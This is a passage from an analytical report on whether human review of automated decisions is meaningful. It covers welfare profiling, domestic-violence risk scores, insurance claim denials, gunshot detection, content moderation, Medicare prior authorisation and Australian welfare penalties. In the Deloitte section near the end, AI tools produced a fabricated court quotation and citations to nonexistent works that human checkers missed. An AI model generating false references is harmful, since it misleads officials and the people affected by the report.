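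Panoptykon, a digital rights foundation, won access to the scoring method in court, which allowed Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues to examine it. They concluded that it failed basic methodological standards. The national audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish the tool by December 2019. The ruling was about the legal basis for the data and did not decide whether the counsellors' review had been adequate.

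### Spain's domestic violence scores

When a woman in Spain reports abuse by a partner, police ask her questions and enter her answers into VioGén, a system that rates her risk of further violence from negligible to extreme. The rating determines what protection she gets, and judges can consider it when she asks for a restraining order. Police can overrule the rating, but officials say officers accept it about 95% of the time, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star.

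Between 2007 and the investigation, current or former partners killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, the system had rated 55 of the women as at negligible or low risk. Some of those ratings were surely mistakes that an attentive officer could have corrected. But a low rating is an estimate of probability, and some women whose risk really is low will still be attacked. To judge the officers' review of the scores, we would need to know what they knew about each woman at the time and whether it contradicted her score.

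According to Spain's Interior Ministry, 8% of the women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. This difference suggests that the ratings have some predictive value, but it doesn't show whether officers' overrides made them more accurate. To find out, the ministry would have to compare outcomes for women whose ratings officers changed with outcomes for similar women whose ratings they left alone. Even this comparison would be difficult, because a woman with a higher rating gets more protection, which may prevent the violence that would have shown the officer was right to raise it.

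Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who helped develop VioGén, defended the acceptance rate to ABC News. In his view, officers experienced with the tool tend to trust it, and it reduces bias from their own subjectivity. He could be right, since fewer overrides mean fewer mistakes if the tool judges risk better than the officers do. But officers who were too busy to disagree would produce the same acceptance rate.

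Outsiders have not been able to settle the question. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, repeatedly offered the ministry a free and confidential internal audit from 2018. The ministry welcomed the idea but did not act on it, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Eticas then audited the system from outside by reverse engineering it, with help from the Ana Bella Foundation. Of the women interviewed, 80% reported problems with the system and only 35% knew their own risk rating, so the rest could not tell the officer if it looked wrong. In conclusions reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Eticas objected that VioGén's evaluators worked for the ministry or the police or had an interest in the result.

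In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of VioGén, its domestic violence programme, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The Interior Ministry said the changes were a scheduled update, according to Spain in English's *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025).

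### Cigna's claim denials

Cigna, a large US health insurer, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check claims for routine tests and treatments. Software compares the procedure with the diagnosis code on the claim. If the pair is on Cigna's list, the claim goes through. Otherwise, it goes to a company doctor, known as a medical director, to approve the denial.

ProPublica obtained internal records with The Capitol Forum and reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees described doctors signing denials in batches without opening a patient's file, and one former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50 claims. The medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. One of them denied 121,000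 claims in the first two months of 2022.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It argued that PxDx speeds up payment of correctly coded claims, and that nobody is refused care, since the check happens after treatment. Patients then sued. Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side sets out its case. It said that a medical director approved a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx still counts as automated decision-making in this report because it sorts claims using a fixed list.

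Part of this disagreement is about what a doctor has to look at. If Cigna's policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor can confirm within seconds that a claim's diagnosis code isn't one of them, and the denial may be correct under the policy. But a doctor who sees only codes can't notice that the clinic entered the wrong one or that the patient had an unusual reason for needing the test.

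Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 blood test, saying it was not "medically necessary", although the test had found the vitamin D deficiency that his doctor suspected. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying that his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer read the medical record and overturned the decision seven months after the test.

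Cigna's doctors may have worked much the same way when no machine was involved. In a later ProPublica article, a former Cigna medical director described colleagues who pasted in denial wording that a nurse had prepared and moved on to the next case. People at the company called this "click and close". Cigna replied that its doctors may not rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation and must review each case objectively and independently. If the former director's account is right, automation bias does not fully explain the fast denials, because doctors under pressure to meet productivity targets also approved their human colleagues' work without reading it.

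No court has yet decided whether the PxDx reviews were adequate. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let some of the patients' claims continue, including claims that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. Cigna has since produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their August *Joint Stipulation* (2026), both sides proposed a schedule under which arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would run until March 2027.

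### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for manual checks. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials checking them received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. An official might therefore search a family's papers for irregularities without knowing which detail had raised the score, or that the applicant's nationality was one of the factors.

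The Dutch officials knew that a case was suspicious but couldn't examine the reasons, which is close to the worst combination for a reviewer. Staff at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, by contrast, don't learn that a model referred a case.

The tax authority stopped using the model in 2020. The government resigned in January 2021 over the wider scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for processing applicants' nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

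### Staff who improved on a system

The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a more encouraging case. Its staff were less likely to follow the county's risk tool when a technical fault made the score wrong. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared four years of staff decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The tool would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children, and the staff reduced it to 9%. In interviews, staff said they looked at a family's whole situation and allowed for things the tool couldn't take into account.

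The smaller gap, together with the staff's response to the fault, is good evidence that they were exercising judgement, though it doesn't prove that they made the right decision about each child. They had independent information about each family, whereas Cigna's doctors, according to former colleagues, saw little more than a code.

### Why an override rate proves little

The Polish and Spanish figures invite the conclusion that staff who accept 99.4% or 95% of outputs are not really reviewing them. That may be true, but the override rate alone can't establish it. With e as the system's error rate, c as the catch rate and f as the false-override rate:

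override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

The deployer knows the override rate, but not how many recommendations are wrong, what share of the wrong ones reviewers catch, or what share of the correct ones they override. Suppose two teams at the benefits agency each review 10,000 recommendations to stop benefits, of which 500 are wrong, and each team overrides 340, or 3.4%. Team A catches 30% of the wrong recommendations and overrides 2% of the correct ones, while Team B catches 68% of the wrong ones and overrides none of the correct ones.

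| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Wrong stops corrected | 150 | 340 |
| Correct stops wrongly overridden | 190 | 0 |
| Errors left after review | 540 | 160 |
| Wrong stops among those approved | 350 of 9,660 (3.6%) | 160 of 9,660 (1.7%) |
| Wrong decisions among the overrides | 190 of 340 (56%) | 0 of 340 |

Team A ends up with more errors than the 500 it started with, while Team B removes two thirds of the 500. A manager who looked only at override rates would think the two teams were equally good.

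An override rate limits the share of errors that reviewers could have caught, because each correction requires changing an output. If Poland's tool was wrong about 5% of people, counsellors who changed 0.58% of profiles caught at most 12% of its mistakes. They could have caught most of its mistakes only if it was wrong about roughly 1% of people or fewer, which is hard to believe given what researchers later found. The same reasoning gives no useful limit for Spain. If 5% of VioGén's ratings were wrong, officers who changed 5% could have corrected anywhere from none to all of the errors.

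Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This holds over thousands of cases but is unfair to a reviewer who has seen only a few. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer has a 36% chance of finding no errors in 20 files.

Review time is also more useful for ruling out a careful review than for proving one. Nobody reads a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but the diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues showed that taking longer doesn't guarantee a good answer.

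### Seeded test cases

The deployer can measure the catch rate directly by deliberately putting errors in the queue. The benefits agency might take an old file in which the right answer is certain, attach another person's tax record to it, and present it as a new recommendation. It then records whether the reviewer overrides the stop. The agency has to use an invented claimant or make sure the result can't affect a real one.

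It should also include cases where the recommendation is known to be correct. Otherwise a reviewer who overrides everything would get a perfect catch rate.

If reviewers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors, the standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100, or about 4.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 9 points either way, so the true catch rate is plausibly between 61% and 79%. The agency would need 400 test cases to halve that margin. A hundred cases are enough to show that a team isn't catching 95% of errors, but not that it has improved from 70% to 75%. Results for individuals are much less precise. A reviewer who catches seven out of ten errors could have a true rate between about 35% and 93%, so that result is a poor basis for discipline.

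The margin covers only the luck of the draw. It doesn't cover the possibility that seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones. The person who invents them will tend to think of obvious mistakes, such as a wrong date of birth, while the system's own mistakes may look convincing to a reviewer for the same reason that they misled the system. Ghanem proposes a ratio that would measure this, in a conceptual article on AI systems that write and test software:

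ρ = miss rate on the system's own errors ÷ miss rate on errors seeded independently

If reviewers miss 30% of the seeded errors but 60% of the system's own, ρ is 2, and the 70% catch rate measured on seeded errors falls to 40% on the system's own. To calculate ρ, the agency needs a set of real errors found in some other way, and it must recalculate ρ whenever the system changes.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test cases, so the agency should vary them and keep them secret. It should repeat the tests too, because a test in the week after training would miss any later decline in reviewers' ability to notice errors. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people who came to rely on a system's direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors, and argues that agencies should test whether staff still detect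 failures after repeated exposure.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another reviewer decides a random sample of the first reviewer's cases without seeing the first decision or the system's output. If the two reviewers disagree, a third person with more time investigates. At the benefits agency, the sample would again have to include claims that the system had passed.

This method uses real cases, so nobody has to guess what a realistic error looks like. It also shows whether first reviewers are following the machine. If second reviewers, who decide without seeing the machine's recommendation, would continue payments in 8% of cases and first reviewers do so in only 1%, the recommendation is probably causing the difference.

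Disagreement doesn't show who is right, however, and in borderline cases both decisions may be reasonable. Agreement can also mislead, because two people who read the same false tax record will probably both stop the payment, and the agency will count the case as correct. A second reviewer needs information that the first one lacked, or permission to get it. The second doctor at Cigna agreed with the first about van Terheyden's test, and only an outsider with the medical record reached a different answer.

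### Appeal reversals

Deployers can count appeals at no extra cost, and the affected person often supplies information that was missing from the file. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that about 80% of the Cigna denials that customers appealed were overturned. It is unclear how many of these were PxDx denials.

A high reversal rate is a warning sign, but it covers only the denials that people appealed. ProPublica found a company document in which Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal and 40 win, a reversal rate of 80%. Even if every appeal is decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4% (only the 40 reversed) to 99% (all but the 10 upheld). People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true share below 80%. But people who are ill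 or don't understand the denial letter may give up on strong cases too.

A reversal doesn't necessarily mean that the first reviewer was careless, because new evidence may have arrived after the first decision. Cigna argues in its court filing that its doctors would overturn a denial if given information showing that the test was necessary. Appeals also leave out errors in the person's favour, because people rarely contest them. Where people have no right of appeal, as with the Polish profiles, there are no reversals to count.

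### Audits of agreements

The errors that reviewers miss are all among the outputs they accepted, so an auditor can draw a random sample of those outputs and investigate each one thoroughly by phoning the claimant, asking the employer for payslips and checking the tax match. This avoids the main weakness of appeals, which only cover cases where someone complains. It also identifies people who are owed money, so the agency can pay them.

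The audit has to be fairly large because missed errors are rare. In a sample of 500 approved stops from each team, an auditor would expect to find about 18 wrong ones for Team A and 8 for Team B. The margins of error overlap, so a sample of that size might not show which team is better. With 2,000 from each team, the difference should be clear.

The auditor should also check the overrides. At Team A, this would show that more than half were mistakes. Together, the two audits let the agency estimate the number of wrong recommendations and the share that reviewers caught, which the override rate doesn't show. Reviewers corrected 150 errors and missed 350, so 500 recommendations were wrong and the catch rate was 30%. The audits also identify the real errors needed to calculate Ghanem's ratio.

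Thorough investigation is expensive, and it works only if there is a right answer to find. Whether a claimant earned the money in a tax record is a matter of fact, but an auditor can't establish from a woman's file whether she was at "low" risk, even with hindsight, because a low-risk estimate can be correct even if she is later attacked. For predictions like VioGén's, an auditor can check whether the officer considered the available evidence, and can compare outcomes across large groups of ratings. Even that would have been difficult in Poland, because the tool's designers chose to measure "employment potential", which nobody can observe, instead of predicting how long a person would be out of work.

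## How is human review contracted out?

The counsellors in Poland, the police officers in Spain and the doctors at Cigna worked for the organisation whose decisions they were checking. Many organisations instead pay an outside firm to do the checking. The people who write the reviewers' instructions, those who see the file and those who answer complaints may then work for different employers.

Outside firms take part in human review in four main ways. The vendor that built the system can also supply the people who check the system's output. A specialist firm can supply reviewers for a system that someone else built. A government can give a private agency the power to make official decisions about people, and an automated system then carries out those decisions. A deployer can pay an outside firm to audit the whole system. The table shows how each arrangement might work at the benefits agency,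 though real contracts vary.

| Arrangement | Who writes the instructions | Who sees the claimant's file | Who can override | Who pays | Who hears the claimant's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor supplies the reviewers | The vendor | The vendor's staff | The vendor's staff, perhaps before the agency sees the case | The agency, in one price for software and review | The agency, which may hold no record of the review |
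| A specialist firm supplies them | The agency writes the rules; the firm trains and supervises | The firm's staff, as far as the agency's software allows | The firm's staff, within the agency's rules | The agency | The agency, which may pass the complaint to the firm |
| A private agency exercises a public function | The government, through law and guidelines | The private agency, which also writes much of it | The private agency first, officials later | The government | The private agency or the government |
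| An outside firm audits the system | The agency and the auditor agree the scope | The auditor sees code, documents and perhaps sample files | Nobody; the auditor can only recommend changes | The agency | Nobody at the auditor, as a rule |

### The case for contracting

Some review has to happen at all hours. Keeping one reviewer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, even without holidays. A small police force that receives a few alerts a night would be paying them mostly to wait, while a firm that serves a hundred police forces can keep the same people busy.

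Languages create a similar problem. The EU has 24 official languages, and an online platform may see only a few disputed posts a day in some of them. A contractor with several clients can use one team of Maltese speakers for all of its clients.

Contractors may also have skills that the deployer lacks. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs federal health insurance for older and disabled people, wanted outside companies to review requests for treatment. It looked for firms that had already managed such reviews for other insurers.

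For affected people, the most attractive argument for contracting out review is that an outsider is more independent of the deployer. Polish counsellors feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed a profile, and a contractor's employee doesn't report to those supervisors. But the deployer, as the client, decides whether to renew the contract. In the Cigna case, the outside reviewer who reversed the refusal of Nick van Terheyden's blood test had also read his medical record, so better information may have mattered as much as independence.

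### Gunshot alerts checked by the vendor

ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection service that US police forces buy, includes human review. When microphones around a city record a loud bang, software estimates where it came from and whether it was gunfire. An employee of the vendor, now called SoundThinking, then decides whether to alert the police.

New York has more than 2,000 of these sensors. According to the New York City Comptroller's June 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, the vendor's reviewers can confirm or change the software's classification of a sound, and the vendor designed the review to take less than 60 seconds. Reviewers dismiss most of the sounds, and the police receive no alert about those.

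The vendor also writes the reviewers' instructions. *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech*, an Associated Press story, cites an internal document describing training that makes a reviewer "decisive and accurate in their classification". Experts told the agency that such guidance, combined with the time limit, could push reviewers towards calling a doubtful sound a gunshot. The same document describes trying to avoid doubtful alerts, which should have the opposite effect. A one-minute limit is easier to justify here than it would be for a medical file, because the recording is short and a wounded person could die if help is delayed.

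ShotSpotter told the Associated Press that its reviewers agree with the software more than 90% of the time, and that it had invested in them for the other 10% (*ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech*, Manufacturing Business Technology). Like any override rate, this figure doesn't show whether the reviewers or the software were right when they disagreed. The company also says its data on millions of incidents prove that human review makes the service more accurate, according to Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Employees Not Only Have The Power To Alter Gunshot Reports*.

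New York's contract did little to test that claim. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the Comptroller found the contract's performance standard gave ShotSpotter "artificially high ratings" because it didn't measure whether alerts led to confirmed shootings. Police confirm a shooting when they find evidence such as a bullet casing, a video, a witness or a victim. Someone who fires into the air and drives off may leave no evidence, so an unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily false.

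Counting confirmed shootings also can't reveal real gunshots that reviewers dismissed. A police force could check for these by safely firing rounds at a known time and place without warning the vendor. These seeded test cases would show how often the software and reviewers together caught a real shot.

Techdirt makes the more serious allegation that the vendor's staff alter classifications and locations to suit the police. The vendor denies changing findings to help them. According to *Shots in the Dark*, it says findings can change after the first alert because later forensic analysis may find more rounds or give a better estimate of the time or place.

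The reason matters most in court, because prosecutors use these findings as evidence. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (Max, 2023) criticises the use of such untested technology in criminal cases. A defendant would want to know how the software first classified the sound, who changed the classification and why, but the vendor holds those records. Similarly, someone whom officers stop after a false alert can complain to the police, but the police didn't classify the sound.

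### Moderators from a specialist firm

Social media platforms write their own rules and run their own detection software, but many hire outsourcing firms such as Accenture and Teleperformance to supply moderators. As Tech Policy Press explains, the software selects posts that look suspicious, removes some before a moderator sees them, and sends the rest to a moderator. The moderator then ticks boxes that correspond to the platform's reasons for removal.

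Suppose a woman writes a post in Slovene that quotes a threat from a former partner, to warn other people about him. The software flags her post as a threat. A contractor's moderator in another country sees the post, but perhaps not the conversation around it. The moderator can override the software only if the platform's rules let people quote a threat in order to condemn it. Otherwise, the moderator has to remove the post, even after understanding what happened.

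The platform pays the contractor and decides what the moderator can see and which options the software offers. The contractor pays the moderator and sets the shifts. If the moderator notices that the software keeps flagging people who quote threats, the contractor can only report the problem to the platform, where someone has to care enough to change the software or the rules.

When a platform removes a user's post, the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to give the user reasons and state whether it used automated means, but not to say who employed the moderator. The user can complain to the platform, and the Act requires "staff" to supervise how complaints are handled. If a contractor's employees count as staff, the firm that removed the post might also handle the complaint.

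The act requires the largest platforms to publish the number of people who moderate content in each official EU language, along with their qualifications, training and support. Platforms must also report on the accuracy of their automated tools. If a platform reports no Slovene-speaking moderators, for example, there is good reason to doubt its review of Slovene posts. The figures are much less useful for judging the review itself, because the act doesn't require platforms to separate employees from contractors, and a headcount doesn't show how many hours each person works in a language.

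An opinion article in Tech Policy Press describes moderators as under pressure to work faster, subject to strict instructions and "systematically silenced for speaking out". It gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common these conditions are. Confidentiality agreements make it harder for moderators to describe their work, which helps explain why outsiders know so little about it.

The article also argues that human review can't keep up with automation, because a platform with enough people to review every decision faithfully could have had them make the decisions instead. This is a good objection to reviewing everything, but it is less convincing if software handles obvious spam and sends only the difficult posts to people, since the platform then needs far fewer reviewers. That arrangement works only if the software can identify the difficult posts, and it may have classified the threat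 in Slovene as an easy one.

*Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) reviews research on content moderation and identifies 14 factors that influence whether human involvement is meaningful. It concludes that researchers still don't understand well enough what determines the quality of decisions that humans and machines make together. Outsourcing moderation may also divide responsibility for the conditions that affect quality, so that neither the platform nor the contractor can ensure good review alone. For example, the contractor may run the training while the platform controls the software and the number of posts to review.

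### Medicare's WISeR model

The US government's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model combines two of the arrangements, with technology companies supplying both the software and the reviewers for a public insurance scheme. It concerns prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before a treatment whether it will pay. Private insurers have long hired specialist firms for this work. One of the largest, EviCore, belongs to the same group as the insurer Cigna, so a contractor isn't always independent of the insurer.

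WISeR began on 1 January 2026 in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington, and will run until the end of 2031, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* lists the companies as Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter. Each covers one state.

The government wants to reduce fraud and overuse in selected services, including skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* reports that spending on them ranged from $143 per person in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma, against $310 nationally. Differences in use and price drove the gap. Patients' needs alone are unlikely to explain a nearly fivefold difference, so the government has a reasonable case for checking these claims. But the spending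 figures don't show which claims are wasteful, so the companies have to decide that case by case.

A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient. If the doctor doesn't, the company reviews the claim after treatment, before Medicare pays. The companies must apply Medicare's existing coverage rules. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a licensed clinician must review every refusal. Approvals of advance requests don't require this review, so software could presumably approve a request alone. If the doctor didn't ask in advance, a clinician reviews the claim whatever the outcome.

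CMS pays the companies for refusals. PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?* quotes the original terms, under which a company receives "a percentage of the reduction in expenditures" that results from its review. When a company refuses a service in advance, CMS starts with the average Medicare spending on that service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. When a company refuses a claim after treatment, CMS starts with the amount Medicare would have paid.

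If the regional average is $2,000 and the company's share is 10% after adjustments, the company would earn $200 for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CMS Launches WISeR Model to Curb Medicare Overuse* (2025) warned before the model began that this gives companies an incentive to deny more claims. This prediction was based on the payment terms, not on evidence that any company had refused necessary care.

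CMS argues that its safeguards discourage wrong refusals:

- A company can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, and must bear the cost of processing every resubmission.
- A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times, and can ask to discuss each resubmission with a clinician.
- The company loses its payment if someone overturns the refusal on resubmission or appeal.
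- CMS audits decisions and can cut the company's pay for inaccuracy or delay, order it to improve, or remove it from the model.

Most of these protections work only if a doctor or patient keeps pursuing the case. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 requests and doctors successfully contest 20. The company loses $4,000 but keeps $16,000, unless an audit finds the other 80 errors. The audits are therefore the most important safeguard, and how well they work will depend on how many refusals CMS checks and how much pay a company can lose.

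CMS was also considering exempting doctors and suppliers from review if they get 90% of their requests approved during a trial period, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. This would save reviewers' time.

CMS tells doctors with questions about a decision to contact the company, and patients to contact their doctor. Both can appeal through Medicare's usual process. A fall in spending alone won't show that the model works, since wrongful refusals save money too. A better early test would compare the companies by how often they refuse and how many of their refusals CMS reverses on audit or appeal.

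### Australia's employment providers

In Australia, a contractor's employee makes a judgement and an automated system then acts on it. People who receive unemployment payments have to meet "mutual obligations", such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) pays 41 outside providers to help recipients find work and check that they comply. More than two thirds of job seekers have a provider, and the rest use an online service.

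DEWR has delegated legal powers to these providers, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains. A provider sets the job seeker's plan, decides whether they had a valid reason for missing a requirement, and can record a demerit or suspend their payment. After five demerits in six months, Services Australia, the government's payments agency, assesses whether the person can meet the plan. If it decides they can, they enter the Penalty Zone. There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third leads to cancellation and at least four weeks without payment.

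Suppose Dan, who is in the Penalty Zone, misses an appointment because his daughter is in hospital. His provider records a failure, and the system suspends his payment immediately. In the earlier zones, he would have had five business days to explain first. Services Australia then interviews him, accepts his excuse and rejects the failure, so he avoids the penalty. But his payment has already stopped, and his rent may have been due that day.

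Services Australia often disagrees with providers. Between April 2022 and July 2024, it investigated 18,170 failures that providers had recorded against people in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27% of them, or about 4,900. The most common reasons for rejection were medical conditions and confusion about the requirement. In three months of 2024, it assessed 3,820 people who were close to entering the zone and found that 51% could not meet the plans their providers had set.

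These figures are better evidence than Cigna's appeal reversals, because Services Australia examines such cases without waiting for a complaint. But they cover only people whose cases reached Services Australia, and the most common reason for finding someone unable to meet their plan was information they had newly disclosed. Job seekers may already have told their providers some of it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found providers' records "minimal and generic", and noted that a provider may not have written down what the job seeker told it.

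Most suspensions never reach that second check. In the 2023–24 financial year, providers issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 people, and only 6,895 of those people later received a financial penalty. Government officers therefore decide a small number of severe cases, while providers stop payments for far more people, usually for a shorter time.

Complaining about a provider's decision is difficult. Services Australia doesn't review demerits, and sends people who dispute one back to the provider or to DEWR. Job seekers can ask Services Australia to review a suspension, but the Ombudsman found no clear and consistent public information about which provider decisions it would review. Of 11,652 complaints over two years, 94% were about providers. DEWR couldn't tell the Ombudsman how those complaints had ended, or how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged.

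DEWR also knew little about how well providers made decisions. It rates their performance as high, moderate or low, and gives a "moderate" rating when it has too little data to judge. A provider with poor results could therefore benefit from supplying less evidence. DEWR recovered A$7.07 million from providers and issued 11 warning notices in two years, and it later declined to extend 10 of 176 licences. The Ombudsman considered DEWR's compliance activity low for a system in which officials overturned so many decisions.

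Using public employees didn't guarantee meaningful review either. A change in the law required officials to consider whether cancelling a payment was appropriate, but the system kept cancelling payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the first of the two reports, found that the officials hadn't considered the question, according to Information Age. This led to 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people, though all of them had also had a provider whose earlier decisions may have put them at risk. By December 2025, 604 of them had received compensation totalling about A$873,000.

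The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* reports that the government has since announced A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers who will consider people's circumstances before reducing or cancelling payments. Advocates replied that more staff at Services Australia would make no difference to people whose payments are suspended by outsourced providers. Suspensions are far more common than penalties, so the advocates' objection concerns the larger share of cases.

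According to DEWR, two of the paused powers resumed on 26 October 2026, including cancellation when a suspended person doesn't reconnect with their provider within four weeks. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) reports that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under these rules in one year before the pause. The remaining powers should return in early 2027. The head of the department had promised to resume the paused powers only once the necessary safeguards were in place (Duggan, 2026, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*).

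### Deloitte's audit of the Australian system

In December 2024 DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the computer system behind these penalties followed the law and the department's policies. The department agreed the scope, supplied the evidence and paid for the work. Deloitte could report problems but had no power to restore anyone's payment.

A deployer that pays for an audit can still receive unfavourable findings. InnovationAus' *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier* reports that the review compared Australia's system with those of New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, and rated it behind the others in all six categories. The review also found that Australia applied automated penalties with almost no discretion for individual cases.

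But the audit's scope limited what it could find. The Antipoverty Centre, in *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government’s wilful negligence*, complained that the audit excluded inconsistency in how providers apply suspensions, and that Deloitte hadn't received enough evidence to review it. The centre campaigns against the whole penalty system, but its complaint fits Deloitte's description of the job, which was mainly to compare computer code with law and policy. Such an audit can show that a suspension follows correctly from a recorded failure, but not whether the provider should have recorded the failure.

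The report, dated 4 July 2025, also contained false references. Fortune (2025) reports that they included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment and academic works that didn't exist. In a September letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) said staff had used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI to analyse the system's code, but the letter doesn't mention any agreement to these later uses.

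Deloitte had its own human-in-the-loop safeguard. According to the letter, staff were trained to check AI output against source materials, and their review corrected some errors but missed others. In an October letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) went further and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Perhaps someone looked at the references without opening the sources. Looking up a book title takes a few minutes and is much easier than deciding whether a job seeker had a good excuse.

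Deloitte and DEWR disagree about what the firm disclosed. Deloitte said in its September letter that it had told DEWR what caused the errors. DEWR (2025) wrote to the firm that nobody had told the department that AI was the cause.

Deloitte issued a corrected version on 26 September and maintained that the changes didn't affect its findings. That may be true of the code analysis, which didn't depend on the false citations. But DEWR warned that the errors could undermine the report's substance and credibility, since readers had to trust that Deloitte had checked the code more carefully than the citations. Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of the roughly A$440,000 contract, according to CFO Dive.

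Neither Deloitte's review nor the department caught all the errors before the report came out. An academic named Rudge spotted them and the Australian Financial Review reported them, which was possible only because the department had made the report public. In the original version of its *Statement of Assurance* (2025), which accompanied the report, Deloitte accepted "no duty of care" to anyone except the Australian Government, which left out job seekers.

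## Why can contracted review become a formality?

When Deloitte delivered its review of Australia's welfare penalties, the government knew the price and delivery date but not how carefully anyone had checked the references. The Finance Department told a Senate hearing that it learned of the errors from media reports, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records a second round of corrections in February 2026.

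A deployer that buys review case by case knows even less. At the benefits agency, someone who approves everything unread is still right 95% of the time. The agency can see how many files came back, how fast and at what price, but not whether anyone read them. Economists call it moral hazard when one party pays for another's effort but can't observe it. Bauer (2026) applies the idea to the AI Act in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, arguing that the ability to oversee a system can't be seen in the output and that proof of training is a poor guide to it.

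Competition makes this worse. Suppose one firm's bid allows six minutes per file and another's allows one. The faster firm can charge much less, and the agency can't tell from the returned files that the review was less careful, so the slower firm has to cut its time or lose the contract. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) quotes Mark Graham, director of the labour research unit Fairwork, who says the ease of moving moderation jobs "creates a race to the bottom" for wages, conditions and protections. Graham was talking about workers rather than accuracy, but the time allowed for each case is one of the easiest things for a firm to cut.

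### What fits into a shift

A reviewer who must clear 400 cases in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. If a proper check takes six minutes, one reviewer can check 80 cases in a shift, and the agency would need five reviewers to check all 400.

A conscientious reviewer might check some files properly and glance at the rest. If a glance takes ten seconds, the reviewer has time for 70 proper checks and 330 glances in a shift. About 20 of the 400 recommendations are wrong, and choosing the 70 files at random would catch three or four of them. The reviewer could do better by picking suspicious files, but only if the screen shows signs of a possible error.

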